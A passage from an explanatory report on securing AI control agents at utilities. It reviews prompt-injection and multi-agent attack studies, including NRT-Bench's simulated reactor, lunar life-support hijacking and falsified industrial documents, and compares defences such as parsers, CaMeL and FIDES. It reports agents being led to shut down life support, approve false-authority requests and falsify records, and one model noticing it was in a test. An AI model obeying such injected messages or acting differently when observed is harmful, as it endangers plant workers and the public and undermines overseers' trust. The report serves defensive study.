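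Checking facts may also fail to stop a persuasive argument. The researchers told their attacking model to rely on reasons, such as the harm of delay, and not to invent quotes or agreements. It succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of cases but rarely against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers treat this result with caution because the attacker sometimes broke the rule by claiming that the user had agreed.

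### Failures that need more than one agent

Some failures arise only from a combination of messages, so checking each message on its own would miss them. Yang and colleagues describe cases in which pieces of a request look harmless separately but become harmful when agents combine them. In other cases, truthful reports lead a group of agents to a false conclusion.

Honest requests from different agents can easily combine to overload a power line. Suppose a line has 0.3 megawatts to spare and two aggregators' agents each ask for another 0.2 megawatts. Either request would be safe alone, but granting both would overload the line. Agreement between agents can also mislead. If three agents confirm that a line has room but all rely on the same faulty forecast, the control agent has only one piece of evidence.

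Researchers often show that an attack works in a group of agents without showing that the group made any difference. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that could also work against one agent, and only six of these compared the group with a single agent. If the attack would have worked on a single agent anyway, the utility needs to fix that agent, and changing how its agents communicate may not help.

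The tests also differ from the utility's situation in how the group of agents can change. In 42 of the 44 tests, the group stays the same throughout. The other two let the system create new agents, but under a single administrator. None covers what happens when an unfamiliar company's agent joins partway through, or when a trusted company replaces its agent.

Recovery is another neglected subject. A utility that discovers a malicious message can revoke the sender's key, but the control agent may have stored a summary of the message in its memory or passed it to other agents. Unless the utility finds and removes those copies, the message can still influence a decision weeks later.

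### From email and code to power lines

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that write code, browse the web, handle email or share office data. Yang and colleagues caution that a weakness found in a benchmark does not show that the same failure is common in deployed systems. The mechanism also applies to industrial control, because a control agent built on a language model reads its instructions and its messages as one sequence, but the success rates there could be higher or lower.

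Attacks may succeed less often against a control agent because it can have far fewer tools than a coding assistant, and an attacker would first need a registered sender's key or control of that sender's agent. The utility can also limit the number of attempts, for example by suspending any sender after three strange requests, which makes the task much harder for an attacker that needs dozens of messages to find one that works.

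Other features of industrial work make attacks easier or more harmful. Operators want the agent to respond to emergencies, the situation in which Xu and colleagues saw agents disclose too much. An attack can also cause a blackout, which no one can undo, whereas an office user can often delete a bad file or apologise for an email. NRT-Bench, which tests AI operators in a simulated control room, is closer to these conditions than the office experiments.

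The age of the model may be the largest difference between an office assistant and a control agent. An office assistant can move to a new model within weeks, but operational technology (OT) changes far more slowly. If a utility tests a control agent in 2026 and then doesn't update its model, the agent could face attackers who use models from 2030.

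## Tests of AI operators in simulated control rooms

Researchers can use a simulated plant to see what a misled agent would do to equipment without putting anyone at risk. The most detailed test of this kind, *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026), put a team of language-model agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant and sent them misleading messages from outside. In this test, as in an attack on a district's solar export limits, an outsider who cannot operate the equipment directly tries to get an agent to misuse it, though a nuclear plant is far more complex.

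### Five AI operators and a simulated reactor

Each agent has a job from a real control room. The senior reactor operator has final command. The reactor operator runs the nuclear side of the plant, the turbine operator runs the steam and power side, and a field operator makes small adjustments. A safety advisor reviews the others' decisions. In any one run, the same language model plays all five roles.

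The plant is a program that tracks 14 quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, and updates them by fixed rules. From these it calculates the state of six critical safety functions: control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, removal of heat from the plant, integrity of the cooling circuit, integrity of the containment building, and control of radioactivity. Each function is intact, degraded or lost. If any function is lost, the attack has succeeded and the run ends.

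Many earlier tests had a second language model judge whether an agent's reply was harmful. That judge can flag an alarming reply that changes nothing, or miss a calm agreement to an adjustment that later overheats the core. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring harm by the state of the plant. They also record which message led to the harm.

The attacker can only send messages, through four channels.

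| Channel | Whom the attacker poses as or controls | Closest case in the solar example |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A regulator, a member of the public or an outside company | A stranger who writes to the utility |
| Impersonated insider | A manager or maintenance worker at the plant | Someone posing as the utility's own engineer |
| Supplier | A vendor that sends advisories or draft procedures | The company that makes the inverters |
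| Auxiliary agent | An AI agent that the operators may consult | The aggregator's agent, after an intruder has taken it over |

A session lasts up to ten messages. After each message, the attacker receives a short summary of how the operators reacted and whether any safety function changed. It can then adjust its approach. Almost all the losses came within the first three messages, so a rule that suspends a sender after three strange requests would often act too late.

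Ordinary software assigns every proposed action to an authority class before it can affect the plant. The class depends only on the type of action, whether the target is a safety system, and whether the plant is in a normal, abnormal or emergency state. An agent cannot choose its own class, so an attacker gains nothing at this stage by persuading it that a major change is routine. These are some of the classes for safety systems:

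| Action on a safety system | Normal | Abnormal | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or report | L1 | L1 | L1 |
| Minor adjustment | L2 | L3 | L4 |
| Major adjustment | L3 | L4 | L4 |
| Bypass | Denied | Denied | Denied |

Low-class actions take effect immediately. Higher-class actions need approval from a console that applies fixed rules in place of a human supervisor.

### How often the plant lost a safety function

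Lee and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, an attacking model wrote new messages for each of two operator models, in 574 sessions per model. In the other, the researchers replayed 149 recorded sessions word for word against four models. Replay makes the models easier to compare, but the attacker can no longer adapt to what the operators do.

| Operator model | Replayed sessions lost, of 149 | Lost by this model alone | Auxiliary-agent sessions lost, of 17 | Loss rate with new attacks |
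|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 | 2 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 | 4 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 | 4 | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 | 1 | Not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best in the replay but worse than GPT-5.4 mini against new attacks. A utility that chose its model from the replay alone could choose the one that is weaker against a live attacker. Adaptation by the attacker probably explains part of the difference between the replay rates and the rates against new attacks. The replay set also left out sessions with fewer than three attacker messages, and so missed the quickest successes, which may explain some of the rest.

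The auxiliary agent is the only channel with its own published rates. Attacks through it caused losses in 11 of 68 replayed runs across the four models (16%), compared with 11% for all sessions. New attacks through this channel succeeded 28.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 47.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, both above the model's overall rate. These results are consistent with the earlier evidence about peer agents, but 17 sessions are too few to show that this channel is the most dangerous.

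The closest figures for an impersonated insider come from attacks in which the attacker posed as the plant manager. These caused 9 losses in 76 replayed runs, which is about average. New attacks of this type succeeded 24.2% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 50.0% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

False claims of authority were the most effective strategy in the new attacks, succeeding in 37.8% of attempts against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Gradual escalation over several messages was second, at 29.2% and 50.3%. Signature checks would do little to stop a registered agent from escalating this way.

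### Guardrails and the safety advisor

NRT-Bench has ten optional guardrail settings, including a signature check on incoming messages, a two-person rule for major actions, a requirement to cite a procedure, and a lock on critical alarms. With all ten on, the loss rate in the new attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails work only on clearly structured actions, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote its harmful decisions as ordinary prose. If so, the design of the test system is partly at fault, because a utility can build its software so that prose never changes a set point.

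The safety advisor could only give advice in these runs. The table shows the loss rate without the advisor and then with it.

| Start of the session | Guardrails | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Off | 26.4% → 18.1% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Normal running | On | 20.8% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Small coolant leak | Off | 23.6% → 40.3% | 40.8% → 33.3% |
| Small coolant leak | On | 29.2% → 29.2% | 44.4% → 33.3% |

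Lee and colleagues emphasise the second row, where the advisor almost eliminated losses for one model and increased them for the other. In their logs, the Claude Haiku 4.5 advisor approved many requests based on false authority that the GPT-5.4 mini advisor opposed, which may explain the difference.

On average over the four rows of the full table, the advisor lowered the loss rate by about 3 percentage points for both models, so the table does not support the conclusion that it helps one and hurts the other. Each figure in the table comes from about 72 sessions, so a difference of up to 15 points could easily be chance. Only two of the advisor's eight effects are larger than that, both for GPT-5.4 mini and in opposite directions. An advisor built on a language model may therefore have unpredictable effects, so a utility should test it with the exact model and settings it plans to use.

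An advisor that runs on the same model as the operators also gives a weak second opinion. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that, in forecasting, ten agents built on one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters because they tended to make the same mistakes.

### What the simulated plant leaves out

The loss rates are not estimates of how often an attack would cause a nuclear accident. The plant is an abstract program, and Lee and colleagues say their results concern coordination among agents, not reactor physics. A real reactor also has separate protection hardware, while everything in NRT-Bench is software in a single simulation. This difference matters less for a water pump with no safety instrumented system.

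The approval console is also not much like a human supervisor, who might telephone the supposed sender or, through consent fatigue, approve the request without reading it. NRT-Bench cannot show which is more likely. Attacks that tried to exploit the console's rules succeeded 37.5% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 49.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5.

There is also no published loss rate for runs without an attacker. In 94 of the 149 replayed sessions, the plant developed a small coolant leak that could become serious if the operators handled it badly, so some of the losses may be ordinary mistakes. *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, 2026) shows that such mistakes are common, at least with an older model. Cha works at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, which also took part in NRT-Bench. With no attacker present,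 Cha had GPT-4o shut down and restart a simulated reactor, a procedure with 66 steps. Over 100 runs of each design, the completion rate was 78.46% for a team of three agents and 66.12% for a single agent.

Other limits could make the replay rates too low. The attacker developed some of its messages against one particular model, so they may be less effective against the models in the replay. Lee and colleagues also gave the attacker only redacted summaries, although the simulator can show it the full plant state and the operators' internal messages. On the other hand, the replay set has no sessions with the strongest combination of defences, which would probably have lowered the rate for GPT-5.4 mini.

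### Whether a team should mix models

Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues report that the models' failures barely overlapped, and suggest that diversity among models may matter as much as the robustness of each one. They calculate that none of these attacks would have succeeded if the plant had carried out an action only when all four models allowed it. They present this as an upper bound because they never ran a mixed team.

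The small overlap is weaker evidence for diversity than it seems. If the four models failed independently at the rates in the table, the chance that a session defeated none of them would be 0.913 × 0.886 × 0.886 × 0.879, or about 0.63, so about 55 of the 149 sessions would defeat at least one. The actual number was 50, so the failures overlapped slightly more than independent failures would on average. With independent failures, the expected number of sessions that defeat all four would be only 0.02, so a result of zero would be almost certain.

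Random variation within each model could produce the same pattern. Lee and colleagues ran each model once on each session, with a single random seed. If any attack has roughly a one-in-nine chance of working, four runs of the same model would also fail on mostly different sessions. Finding out how much the mix of models contributes would require repeating the 149 sessions on one model.

A large public competition gives better evidence of what skilled attackers can do. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and reran 2,679 of the successful ones on every model. Many failed when repeated on the same model, which suggests that luck played a part in their first success. But the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44%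 to 81% of the time. A second model with a veto would therefore have stopped 19% to 56% of those attacks, although the attackers had not been trying to beat both models.

Models from the same company are a particularly poor mix, since *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that they have similar weaknesses to prompt injection. Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes when they are not under attack. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even across companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)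 found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

Decades ago, safety engineers debated whether separately written versions of conventional software would fail independently. One proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and found more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that neither experiments nor expert argument could justify assuming independence for life-critical software.

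The rule for combining the models matters at least as much as which models are combined. If the models must vote unanimously, an attacker has to mislead all of them. If a utility instead gives each role to a different model and lets each act within its own authority, misleading any one of them may be enough. In the replay, that would correspond at worst to 50 losses in 149 sessions (34%), about three times the rate of a typical single model.

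Requiring a unanimous vote among different models can block a harmful action, but in an emergency it also blocks a necessary one if a single model objects. It does not protect against an attack that persuades operators to wait while a tank drains. Mixing models makes most sense for actions that the utility can safely postpone, such as lifting an export limit.

### Life support on a simulated moon base

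The four models in NRT-Bench are fairly small, and larger ones have come out since. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) tested some of the larger models in October in a simulated lunar habitat adapted from a NASA simulator. One agent ran the air supply for four crew members and was instructed to keep them alive. It read a communications feed every four simulated hours, and from the seventh reading on, the feed also contained an attacker's text. The sensors remained accurate, so the agent could see that the air was getting worse, and it was able to switch the equipment back on.

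The operator's description of the feed had a large effect. Grok 4.7 shut down life support in all six runs when its standing instructions described the feed as the source of its assignments, but in none of six when they described it as messages from a peer, although the attacker's text was identical. A utility could create the same weakness by telling its control agent to carry out requests from the aggregator. It would be safer to tell the agent that it has no duty to grant them.

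Some newer models did much better. When the feed was presented as a source of assignments, GPT-6 shut down life support in 1 of 33 runs. GPT-5.6 shut it down in 16 of 17, but had switched the equipment back on by the end of 15 of those 16. Claude Sonnet 5 never shut it down in 13 runs across several descriptions of the feed. However, Habdank reused attacks that had worked on the older models without adapting them to the newer ones, so the improvement may not hold against new attacks.

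High stakes did not make the agents more careful. Habdank also tried to get them to skip a redundant check, which would have harmed no one, and no model refused the lethal request significantly more often than the harmless one. GPT-5.6 complied more often with the lethal request, leaving life support off for at least one full shift in 13 of 17 runs and skipping the check in 5 of 17. Habdank warns that the two attacks differed in other ways, including how easily the agent could check their claims. Even so, a utility should not assume that an agent will resist a message just because acting on it would be dangerous.

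In any of these tests, the agent may realise that the plant is simulated. Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation in its recorded reasoning in 54 of 72 runs before any attack arrived. An agent that realises this may be less careful than it would be with a real plant, or it may behave well because it is being tested.

### A US testbed for agents in operational technology

Utilities need a way to run such tests on their own systems, because results for one combination of model, tools and instructions may not apply to another. The US government now offers one. Stormbreaker, from the Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tests language models and AI agents in power systems and other OT. According to the US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), it supports two main methods:

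- **Configuration transfer** changes one or more parts of the system, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. A utility could use it to find out whether a safety advisor helps with one model and hurts with another.
- **Limit discovery** makes a task harder in steps until the model fails. A utility could use it to find out how complicated a fault can become before its agent stops coping.

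Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, a testbed from April 2026. Energy companies can upload their own AI models to Mjölnir, attack them in several ways and compare the damage, according to the US Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The July announcement of Stormbreaker presents it as a way to study AI in both defence and attack, but contains no test results. The announcement does not mention messages from another organisation's agent, so a utility would have to add that case itself.

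### Injected text in industrial documents

Outside text can also reach a plant in paperwork, such as a supplier's safety data sheet or a technician's maintenance notes. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five language models on six kinds of industrial document in November 2026. The models had to turn source material into a standard form, such as a work order based on sensor logs and maintenance notes. The researchers made up the documents and inserted instructions to falsify, omit or leak information, to ignore part of the task, or to break the required format.

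Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. The average hides a very wide range:

| Model | Success rate of all injections |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The first four models are old, and three of them are small, so the average is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. It may be more relevant to plants that run a small model on their own computers to keep data inside the network. Injections succeeded more often at the end of the prompt (73.2%) than inside a source document (57.0%), which is where an outside supplier can normally insert text.

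Falsification was the most successful type of injection on every task. It succeeded in 97% of attempts on maintenance work orders, in all attempts against GPT-4o, and in 45% against Claude Sonnet, which resisted nearly all the other types. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction resembles a legitimate one, because users often tell models to correct a figure. Claude Sonnet sometimes detected an injection but still caused part of the intended harm. In one case, its warning about a possible data leak included the confidential reference number.

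The researchers counted an attack as successful if the planted change appeared in the finished document. No equipment acted on the result. A technician would normally handle a real work order, and might notice an absurd value but probably not a plausible one. Watson and colleagues recommend checking such documents against several sources. For a work order, one source could be the plant's own sensor log, provided the outside document did not also supply the readings.

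## Restricting what an outside message can say

In most of the attacks described so far, the sender could write anything. A utility's third question is what a message may contain, and it can take away much of the sender's freedom before the message reaches the control agent. The table lists the main approaches from strictest to loosest.

| Approach | What reaches the model that chooses actions | What a malicious sender still controls |
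|---|---|---|
| Structured messages | Values from fixed lists and ranges | Which of the permitted values it sends |
| A translator | The same kind of values, which another model extracts from free text | Which of the permitted values come out |
| Separate reading and planning | The operator's instruction only | The values that the reading model extracts |
| Information-flow labels | Outside text only if the agent gives up certain actions | The text, but not the actions that policy reserves for trusted data |
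| Filters and training | The text, unless a filter stops it | Almost everything |

### A request with 52,416 possible forms

Suppose the aggregator manages 26 units in a district. Each request specifies one unit, an export level from 0 to 10 kilowatts in half-kilowatt steps, and one quarter-hour of the following day. With 21 levels and 96 quarter-hours, there are 26 × 21 × 96 = 52,416 possible requests. Each fits into 16 bits, the same space as two letters of plain text.

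The utility runs a parser (a program that checks whether a message fits a definition) that accepts a request only if every field holds a listed value. No field can hold the aggregator's note, so the parser rejects any message that contains it. The parser contains no language model, so persuasive wording in a message cannot change what it accepts.

The utility's engineers can also test their rules on every possible request before they connect the aggregator. Suppose they decide that no unit may export more than 5 kilowatts between 11:00 and 15:00. The rule applies to 10 levels and 16 quarter-hours for each of the 26 units, so it should reject 4,160 requests and leave 48,256. If the software gives different totals, there is a mistake to find.

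Engineers cannot test how an agent responds to every possible free-text message. A 200-character message using only lower-case letters and spaces has about 10²⁸⁶ possible forms, and a small change in wording can change what a model does.

The drawback is that the aggregator can't ask for 5.3 kilowatts or explain that a repair crew needs an exception. Requests like these need another route, such as a telephone call.

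### Language-theoretic security

The case for small input languages is older than language models. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) blame much of computer insecurity on message formats that are too complicated to check and on programs that check them haphazardly. Their approach, language-theoretic security (LangSec), treats valid messages as a formal language with an exact grammar. Designers should keep that language simple, and the program should check the whole message against the grammar before acting on any part of it.

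The reason to keep message formats simple is mathematical. Formal languages fall into classes according to how powerful a program must be to recognise them. For the simplest class, a machine with a fixed number of states can always decide whether a message is valid after reading it once. For the most complex class, a program may never finish checking an invalid message. Even for some simpler classes, no general method can decide whether two grammars define the same language. Two companies' parsers might then read the same message differently, and no test could be guaranteed to find every difference. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise using a parser no more powerful than its input requires.

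The solar request belongs to the simplest class because it has a finite number of forms. A designer can easily leave that class by accident, for example by letting a message give a number of units and then list that many, with no maximum. That message belongs to a harder class because one value determines the structure of the rest. Free text addressed to a language model is far worse by this standard because it has no formal grammar, and the model that interprets the message also determines the response.

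*Implementing a vertically hardened DNP3 control stack for power applications* (Bratus, Crain and colleagues, 2016) applies LangSec to DNP3, the protocol that many control centres use to talk to substations. In 2013 and 2014, security researchers reported more than 30 vulnerabilities in DNP3 products. Only a few of the dozens of commercial versions were free of critical defects. The defects affected both the controllers in charge and the devices in substations. For example, some products could not handle the errors caused by a packet with correct outer headers but no message inside. The versions without critical defects had implemented only a conservative part of the standard.

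Bratus and colleagues turned the DNP3 standard into a grammar, including requirements that appeared only in the accompanying prose, and used it to build a proxy that checks every DNP3 message completely before passing it on. They also isolated the parser so that the control software never handles a raw message. The proxy withstood tools that send a program large amounts of malformed input, which most commercial products did not. Writing the grammar exposed gaps in the standard. For example, it did not specify whether a request to operate equipment is valid if it lists no operations. The team left the grammar permissive in places because existing equipment depended on that leniency. *A Roadmap for Converting an Electric Power Utility Network*, by Millian, Anantharaman and colleagues, proposes parsers of this kind for all of a utility's operational technology.

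The proxy's guarantee covers only the structure of a message, so the utility still needs rules about which values each sender may use.

In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) tested control agents behind this kind of restriction, on a gateway that protects internet-connected devices. Software reduces the network traffic to fixed fields, such as a threat class and a severity between 0 and 1. Language models read the fields and propose responses from a catalogue of ten, and ordinary software makes the final choice. In runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions, the gateway never activated two conflicting responses. This follows from the design, so it is little evidence of whether the models chose well. An attacker who shapes the traffic can still distort the fields and push the gateway towards a permitted but poor response.

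### Turning free text into fields

Some senders will keep writing prose. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, built a translator for personal assistants that deal with companies' agents. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the outside message and fills in fields for the task, such as a hotel's price per night.
2. Ordinary software deletes any field that is not on the list and any value of the wrong type or outside its permitted range.
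3. Software replaces names that no one could list in advance with labels such as "hotel_1". The assistant sees only the label, and the software restores the name in the reply.

The assistant never reads the original message, so an instruction hidden in it can't reach the assistant unless it fits a field. A language model derived the fields from records of honest conversations. Each subject needed between 112 and 217 fields, far more than the three in the solar request.

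The researchers tested the translator with a second firewall, which limits the private data the assistant can see and therefore give away. For GPT-5, the two together cut the success rate of manipulation attempts from 60% to 3% across travel, property and insurance. In travel planning, the translator alone cut it from 55.3% to 1.1%. The firewalls hardly reduced usefulness. With the translator alone, GPT-5 covered 94.5% of the required parts of a travel task, compared with 95.4% without it, and a judging model rated its plans slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell a little more with both firewalls, from 90.3% to 86.9%.

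In the solar example, the translator would extract the unit, level and time from the aggregator's message and drop the note. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the software in the second step catches any error or manipulation that survives the first, but it catches only what doesn't fit the form. If the aggregator asks for 1 kilowatt and the translator writes 10, the software will accept it because 10 is also a valid entry.

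A malicious aggregator gains little from such an error, since it could have asked for 10 kilowatts directly. An honest aggregator is at greater risk, especially if its message quotes someone else's text that misleads the translator. The aggregator's signature doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the original message. The utility could return the completed form for the aggregator to check and sign. A simpler option is for the aggregator to run the translator itself and send only the form, since the utility would then need only a parser.

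About three-quarters of the manipulation that still succeeded involved offers that fitted the form but did not suit the user, such as unwanted insurance extras. In the remaining cases, the assistant made a mistake on its own. False data can also pass if it is in range, and Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that removing the persuasive language may remove a reason for suspicion. For example, the aggregator's request that the utility skip verification deserves investigation, so the utility should keep the original message for its security staff even though the control agent never sees it.

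The method works best when someone can list the relevant fields and most of their values. Export limits are an easy case, but a conversation about an unfamiliar fault is much harder because most of its content would have to go into text fields.

### Keeping the planner away from the message

If the utility cannot list the fields, it can still prevent the text from determining what the agent does. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models, one that plans without receiving untrusted text and one that reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea with an interpreter that runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

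Suppose an operator at the utility tells a CaMeL agent to handle the aggregator's latest request. The planning model receives the operator's instruction and a description of the tools, and writes a short program. The program uses the reading model to extract the unit and level from the message, checks that the aggregator manages that unit, checks the load on the line, and then changes the limit. The interpreter stores the unit and level as variables with tags that record their source, and checks the tags against the utility's policy before each use of a tool.

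The note cannot remove the verification step, because the planning model wrote that step without seeing the message. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, explains that an injection reaching the reading model can change only the value of a variable. That value can still affect which branch of the program runs. For example, if the program contains a shortcut for urgent requests, a sender can trigger it by writing that the request is urgent. This is known as branch steering, and CaMeL does not prevent it.

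Adding more agents creates another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL: a coordinator, a database agent and an agent that sent notifications. They planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator's program placed the database's contents in a sentence and sent it to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as an instruction from its user and sent private data to an outsider. Every agent had followed its own rules, but the untrusted text had become trusted when it passed from the coordinator to the notification agent.

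Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data that the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested five models on 949 attack cases each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of this improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without these defences, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded against it.

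They measured the loss of usefulness partly on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment. One task is to list the sensors on a chiller that could reveal an overheating compressor. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two.

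Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested asset or period and returned data for a similar one, and the rest of the program ran anyway. At a utility, the program could check the load on the wrong line and then raise the limit, which is worse than refusing the request. The program should therefore confirm that the data match the request before using them.

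*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found the same weakness in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Planning in advance was feasible, but a vague task forced the planner to prepare for a rapidly growing number of possibilities. This design suits routine requests about export limits, which follow a few patterns, but works poorly for diagnosing a fault in which each reading determines the next step.

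Multi-CaMeL also assumes a hierarchy in which each agent trusts the one above it as its user. The aggregator has no authority over the utility, so the utility would have to put everything the aggregator sends, including instructions, in the data channel. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave communication between equals to future work.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the interpreter, which can miss some dependencies between values. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises writing the plans in a restricted form of Python, because several of its features make programs hard to analyse. It recommends a smaller language with simple conditions and loops that must end, much the same advice as LangSec gives for messages.

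### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are an example of information-flow control, in which software gives data labels that stay with them as they move. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible version developed at Microsoft. Each piece of data carries one label for trust and another for secrecy. If an agent combines a trusted reading with an untrusted message, the result is untrusted. Before a consequential action, the software checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

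Once an agent reads an untrusted message, all its later decisions are suspect, which would soon leave it unable to act. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or open it and lose access to some actions.

It can also ask an isolated model a question about the hidden text and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text has no limit. FIDES records this capacity in the label, so a policy can let a small untrusted answer influence an action. Under such a policy, the utility could let the 16-bit request, but not a paragraph, set an export limit.

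A label can also list everyone who might have influenced a value. The utility could then let an aggregator's data affect only the limits of that aggregator's customers.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks that includes prompt injections. FIDES stopped every attack when the software enforced suitable policies. Some attacks succeeded when they switched off enforcement, so the labels are useful only if the software enforces policies based on them.

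Defences like this can reduce the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent completes by up to 30%. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider this comparison with undefended agents unfair, because a real agent without such a defence would have to ask a person to approve every consequential action. They counted the approvals instead. The table gives their results for one OpenAI model, o3-mini. Prudentia, their version of FIDES, gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them.

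| Design | Approvals needed for the completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia reduces the number of approvals partly by letting a person endorse a document once, after which the agent treats its contents as trusted. Fewer approvals would help in a busy control room, where people may start to approve requests by reflex. But if an operator endorsed the aggregator's message to save time, the agent would also trust its note about verification.

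A utility could automate the same mistake by labelling every validly signed message as trusted, even when the sender is outside the utility's trust boundary.

The timing of a restriction also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) presents computer-checked proofs about agents that follow a fixed plan. If, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, software has withdrawn every tool that an injection could use, and it never restores them, a single injected call cannot leak anything that the plan would not have revealed anyway. If the software withdraws the tools later, the injection can use them in the meantime.

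The proof covers only leaks of private data, so it doesn't directly apply to harmful actions that leak nothing, such as a false change to an export limit. The same order still makes sense for a control agent, which should lose its power to change limits before it opens the aggregator's message. Dongol points out that an agent whose every action is blocked meets the definition of security, so the utility has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

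Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolation suppresses true claims, such as a genuine approval from one of the utility's engineers, along with false ones. The utility can still let genuine approvals through by adding an approval field to the form. The engineer issues an approval number, the aggregator enters it in that field, and ordinary software looks it up in the utility's records.

### Filters and instruction training

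The loosest defences let outside text reach the model that takes actions. A filter scores each message and blocks suspicious ones or deletes suspicious passages. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so the model can tell where it came from. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to put the operator's instructions first. These methods are popular because they work on messages about any subject and developers can often add them to an existing agent without redesigning it.

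These defences make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. Dongol notes that Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences, including spotlighting, with attacks that adapted to each one. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the same team also defeated a combination of instruction-hierarchy training and a related method in every attempt. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, all 13 models complied with some of the injections. The success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, according to *Bounded Agents* (2026). Even the lowest rate means one success in 200 attempts, which may be tolerable for an email assistant but is too high when outside messages can influence a power line.

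Training can also make a model less likely to report injections. Neither version of Llama 3.3 70B obeyed the conventional injections that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried, but the version with extra training reported 54.6% of them as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the original. A utility that relied on the trained version to report attacks would miss nearly half of these attempts.

Choosing between these methods on published figures is also hard. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) caution in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that the defences work at different layers and that their results are not directly comparable.

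Filters are still useful as alarms. The utility could run one on the original text of every message that its parser rejects or its translator reduces to fields, and call the aggregator if the filter flags something odd. If the filter missed an injection, the utility would get no warning, but the miss would not give the attacker a route to the control agent.

### False requests and the remarks field

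Even the strictest message format allows incorrect requests. An aggregator's agent can name the wrong unit, or state that a household has agreed to a change when it hasn't, and the parser can't detect either error.

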